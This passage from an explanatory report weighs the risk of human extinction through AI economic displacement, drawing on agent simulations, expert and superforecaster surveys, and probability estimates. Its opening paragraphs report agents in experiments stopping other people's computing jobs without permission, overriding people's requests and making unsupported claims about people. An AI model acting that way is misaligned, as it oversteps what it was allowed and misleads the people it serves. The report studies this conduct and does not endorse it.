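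Greed caused only a small part of the problems. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. With another Claude model, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. At the clinic, agents often booked a later day despite having information that a patient was urgent. Some models did behave aggressively. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. In another test, with group meals and trips, agents often overrode someone's request, and more than half of the Claude teams made unsupported claims about a person.

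These results bear on the hope that people would keep their place in the economy if everyone had a loyal AI system. The agents had no hidden aims of their own, yet the people they served did worse than they did with one shared agent. Fairly simple changes helped a great deal. With clearer instructions about urgent patients, Claude Opus 5's clinic teams succeeded 95% of the time, more often than the single agent. In the computing budget test, a team leader told to put the most valuable work first helped similarly, except in the largest groups. Paliskara and colleagues caution that agents that meet by chance in the real world may have no leader.

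### Why a simulated lake says little about extinction

GovSim measures whether agents preserve a resource for themselves. In an extinction scenario, people die because machines have taken the resources people need to live, even if the machines manage those resources well. Five agents could each catch exactly 10 tonnes of fish a month for a century and score perfectly while a village beside the lake starved. Conversely, careless machines might ruin their own power supply long before they took everyone's farmland.

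The simulations also hold the most important conditions constant. They have no courts, no police and no owners who can switch an agent off, and nobody can build a second lake or find a substitute for fish. The agents aren't really hungry, and they follow their instructions on how to treat the resource. Changing one sentence of those instructions made the fishery last four months longer, so the results depend heavily on what the experimenter wrote.

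A more relevant experiment would include villagers who need some of the fish and have nothing to sell. Researchers could tell the agents to maximise their owners' profits without mentioning the villagers, and record how many fish the agents left for them. They could then vary how much the agents gained by taking the remaining fish. This would test the fourth condition for extinction, whether anybody provides for people without income. It couldn't show what governments or owners would do once they noticed.

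### Measurements that would show people losing ground

Employment and labour's share of income will probably keep changing for many reasons, so it would help to track a few measures more directly related to human survival and political influence.

The share of spending that people direct would show whom the economy serves. This share is easy to define badly, because a woman who tells an AI agent to order her groceries still directs the spending. Nobody directs the spending when a company's purchasing system buys chips from another automated company and no person chose the supplier, the amount or the purpose. Statistical offices could ask a sample of firms who approved their recent purchases, much as they already ask about prices.

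A rougher substitute is the share of output that people consume, which is now about four-fifths in the United States by Binder's figures. A fall in this share would be consistent with machine industries producing mainly for each other, but it wouldn't be alarming by itself. Chinese households consume only about 40% of their country's output, and their living standards have risen enormously. A falling share would be worrying if consumption per person were falling too.

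The price of food relative to the lowest incomes is the most direct warning of hunger. This measure applies Sen's formula to a whole population by calculating how many days of basic food the poorest tenth can buy with a day's income from all sources, including benefits. A healthy diet cost about $4.50 a day in 2024, adjusted for price differences between countries, and 2.6 billion people couldn't afford one. Those people were poor long before AI could have affected them. Their number has been falling, so a lasting rise would stand out.

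War and bad harvests also raise food prices, so this figure needs to be read alongside data on farmland rents and sales. If rents rose for years while harvests were good, and the buyers of the land were power companies or data centre developers, competition from machines would be a likely explanation.

Governments' dependence on taxes from wages is a measure of workers' bargaining power. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of all tax revenue, and most of that comes from people's work. If that share fell to 10% because AI companies paid the rest, a government could lose most of its workers' taxes without much trouble, as the rulers of oil states can.

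But such a fall could also be good news, for example if it came from the land tax that Korinek and Stiglitz propose. To tell whether it was, we could look at what governments spent on people who had never worked and couldn't threaten anyone. If revenue from machines grew tenfold but payments to those people didn't keep up with food prices, they would already be in danger, even while most of the population still had jobs.

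## Forecasts and expert surveys

Data on jobs and electricity can't show how likely extinction is, because the decisive steps would come much later. Several people have estimated the probability anyway, with answers from well under 1% to 85%, but they were often answering different questions.

### Three individual estimates

Critch gives the highest estimate for extinction through displacement. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put a 50% chance on industrial dehumanization, in which people gradually cede the Earth to AI and die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He thought most of this risk lay between 2030 and 2040, and that in this scenario the last survivors would die between 2040 and 2050. He put another 35% on people losing control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction, which left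 humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI.

Critch gave humanity a 65% chance of surviving early AGI, and a 50% chance of surviving it but going extinct later. These estimates imply that if humanity survives early AGI, it still has a 77% chance of extinction. He didn't calculate them from a model, and his dates are too early for falling births to be the cause.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he put "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, which could include a future in which people survive only as poor digital copies that nobody runs. If he thought a future of competing machines was valuable in itself, he would lower the figure to 5–10%. The lower figure leaves out many futures in which machines replace people,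 because he would then consider those futures acceptable.

Duvenaud's figure also includes AI systems seizing power. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose some influence gradually and then lose control of AI more abruptly. He admits he has no conclusive argument against people keeping a small income forever.

In January 2025, Barnett estimated a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. His estimate allowed for laws that protect workers and for customers who prefer dealing with people. He said he was not predicting starvation, so the estimate covers only part of the second condition for extinction.

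### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In October 2023, it received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

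AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording. Each respondent received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

- The chance that future AI advances cause it. The median answer was 5%.
- The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it. The median was 10%.
- The chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years. The median was 5%.

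Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second answer shouldn't be higher than the first. Different people answered each version, but the samples were large, so the mismatch suggests the numbers are rough.

Other changes in wording had much larger effects. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

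AI Impacts kept the survey invitation vague to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of worried researchers. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, which is fairly good evidence that the result doesn't come from a small group of enthusiasts.

A more serious problem is that the questions combine extinction with disempowerment. Someone who assigns a 9% chance to permanent powerlessness and a 1% chance to extinction should answer 10%, and so should someone with the reverse estimates. AI Impacts acknowledges this and notes that some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their comments.

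Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That is a reason to study those harms too, but it is little evidence of whether 5% is too high.

### AI specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction separately in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The others were experts in various subjects, including about 30 in AI.

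Nobody could wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Hadshar and the institute give these medians, the last two from a survey after the tournament:

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
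| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

The last two rows come closest to the question of displacement. AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a change just as profound. Participants assumed this and estimated the chance of extinction, without naming a cause. Slow displacement can account for only part of their 3% or 7%, alongside takeovers, wars and engineered diseases. The superforecasters' estimate triples between 2100 and 2200, so they put most of the danger in the later century, when a slow process would have had more time. But nobody asked them which process they had in mind, and only 23 AI experts answered these questions.

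The experts weren't a random sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of experts across all subjects had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is particularly interested in extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

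### Why discussion didn't close the gap

The two groups argued for four months, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, but hardly changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants may have looked mainly for evidence that supported their existing beliefs. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, where events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but it could have affected the superforecasters as well.

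Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, tried again in 2023 with 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics. Their question covered both extinction and a permanent collapse of the population or economy by 2100. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, with both giving around a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

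The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

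Over the next thousand years, the two groups' forecasts are much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Sceptics about a sudden catastrophe may therefore take a slow decline seriously, though these figures don't show how much of the 30% is for extinction.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but even that answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Questions about AI's near-term effects on the economy were not among the strongest, so more data on jobs for young programmers would probably not change either group's views much.

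Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

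This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for AGI, but a weaker reason to prefer the experts' extinction estimates. The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. People with better short-term records were no more or less worried about the long term.

### Forecasts from 2026

The institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two possible worlds:

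| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid world roughly meets the first condition for extinction. But this question would miss a slow decline. If food shortages killed 2% of people every year, they would kill 9.6% in five years, just under the threshold. A decline caused by too few births might involve no extra deaths.

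The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so many of them expect governments to act. They also gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Losing democracy would weaken one of the main protections for people who had lost their wages.

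The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050. The definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so a world with AGI could still need human miners and electricians.

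These dates may again be too late. The experts' median forecast was also that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### The question nobody has asked

None of these surveys gives a separate estimate for extinction through slow economic displacement. Critch's 50% comes closest, but it is one person's estimate and includes armed conflict. A better survey question might be: "If machines do nearly all paid work by 2070 and no AI system seizes power by force, what is the chance that fewer than 5,000 people are alive in 2300?" A second question could cover the chance that people are alive but permanently powerless.

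Tiny probabilities are hard to estimate, even when the question is well defined. In one survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this effect explains its own results, because someone who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This reasoning seems right, but it doesn't show which format produces better estimates.

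There is also no record to check the extinction estimates against, whereas a weather forecaster can count how often it rained on days given a 30% chance of rain. As a partial substitute, Duvenaud is working on training a language model only on text from before 1930 and testing how well it predicts the headlines of 1940. This could show whether a method is good at predicting social change over ten years, though predicting an unprecedented event over a century would be much harder.

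### Multiplying the five conditions

Another approach is to estimate the probability of each of the five conditions and multiply the estimates. For example, chances of 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 10% give a product of 0.36%, which looks reassuringly small.

But this treats the conditions as independent. Suppose instead that they all depend on whether people keep control of the machines, and that there is a 20% chance people don't. The invented figures below have the same averages as before.

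| Condition | Average | People lose control | People keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all the necessary work | 60% | 80% | 55% |
| People lose wages, property and benefits | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Machines use the resources people need | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Nobody provides for people | 30% | 90% | 15% |
| No group survives anywhere | 10% | 40% | 2.5% |
| All five, multiplied | 0.36% | 21% | 0.02% |

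The overall chance is a fifth of 21% plus four-fifths of 0.02%, or about 4.2%. That is more than 11 times the first estimate, even though nobody has become more pessimistic about any single condition.

The true figure could also be below 0.36% if the wealth that machines created made people more likely to receive help.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways by 2070. He split the estimate into steps and allowed for links between them by judging each step as if the earlier ones had happened. Hadshar reports that he multiplied 65%, 80%, 40% and 65% to get about 14%.

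Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of extinction by only one route. A war fought with machines, or an industry that overheated the planet, could kill everyone while people still had wages and property. If such routes carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the total in the example would rise from 4.2% to about 6%.
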